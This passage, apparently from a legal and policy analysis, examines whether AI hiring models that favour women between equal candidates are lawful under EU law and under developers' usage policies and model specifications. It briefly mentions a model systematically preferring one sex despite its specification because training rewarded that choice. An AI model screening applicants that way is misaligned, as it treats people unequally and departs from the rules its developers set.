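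A model that always chooses the woman from two equally qualified candidates resembles the rule in *Kalanke*, because it makes no exception for a man with a special claim. To be lawful, the preference would have to apply only where women are under-represented, and someone would have to compare the candidates' individual circumstances before breaking the tie. The same reasoning could support a preference for men in nursing, where they are under-represented. EU law generally requires large listed companies that fall short of gender targets for their boards to prefer the under-represented sex when choosing between equally qualified board candidates.

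### Developers' rules

Developers' usage policies mostly regulate how an employer uses a model and do not specify how the model should choose between a man and a woman. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions about employment without human review. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment, unless a person supervises them.

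Anthropic's usage policy lists CV screening as a high-risk use. A qualified professional must review the output of such uses, and the customer must disclose that it uses AI. In 2025 the company limited these requirements to products whose output goes to consumers. They probably still apply to a job-search service advising a woman about her career, but it is less clear that they apply to an employer's internal screener.

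Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should ignore irrelevant details and implicit biases and treat similar cases consistently across demographic groups. This is close to equal treatment and does not support a general preference for women. A model that favors the woman when two CVs are otherwise identical departs from the Model Spec, even if its training rewarded that choice.

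Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes fairness and equality among the many values Claude should weigh. It also says Claude should never help an employer or other business discriminate illegally against Claude's users. When a recruiter screens applicants with Claude, however, the user is the recruiter, not the applicant. The rule therefore more clearly covers a jobseeker who asks Claude what salary to request than one whose CV an employer uploads.

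These rules leave the employer to choose the selection criteria, test the model in each occupation and comply with local law. They rely heavily on human review, although Wilson and colleagues present evidence that people tend to follow biased advice. A recruiter could satisfy the wording of a human-review rule by approving a model's shortlist without seeing the rejected applications.
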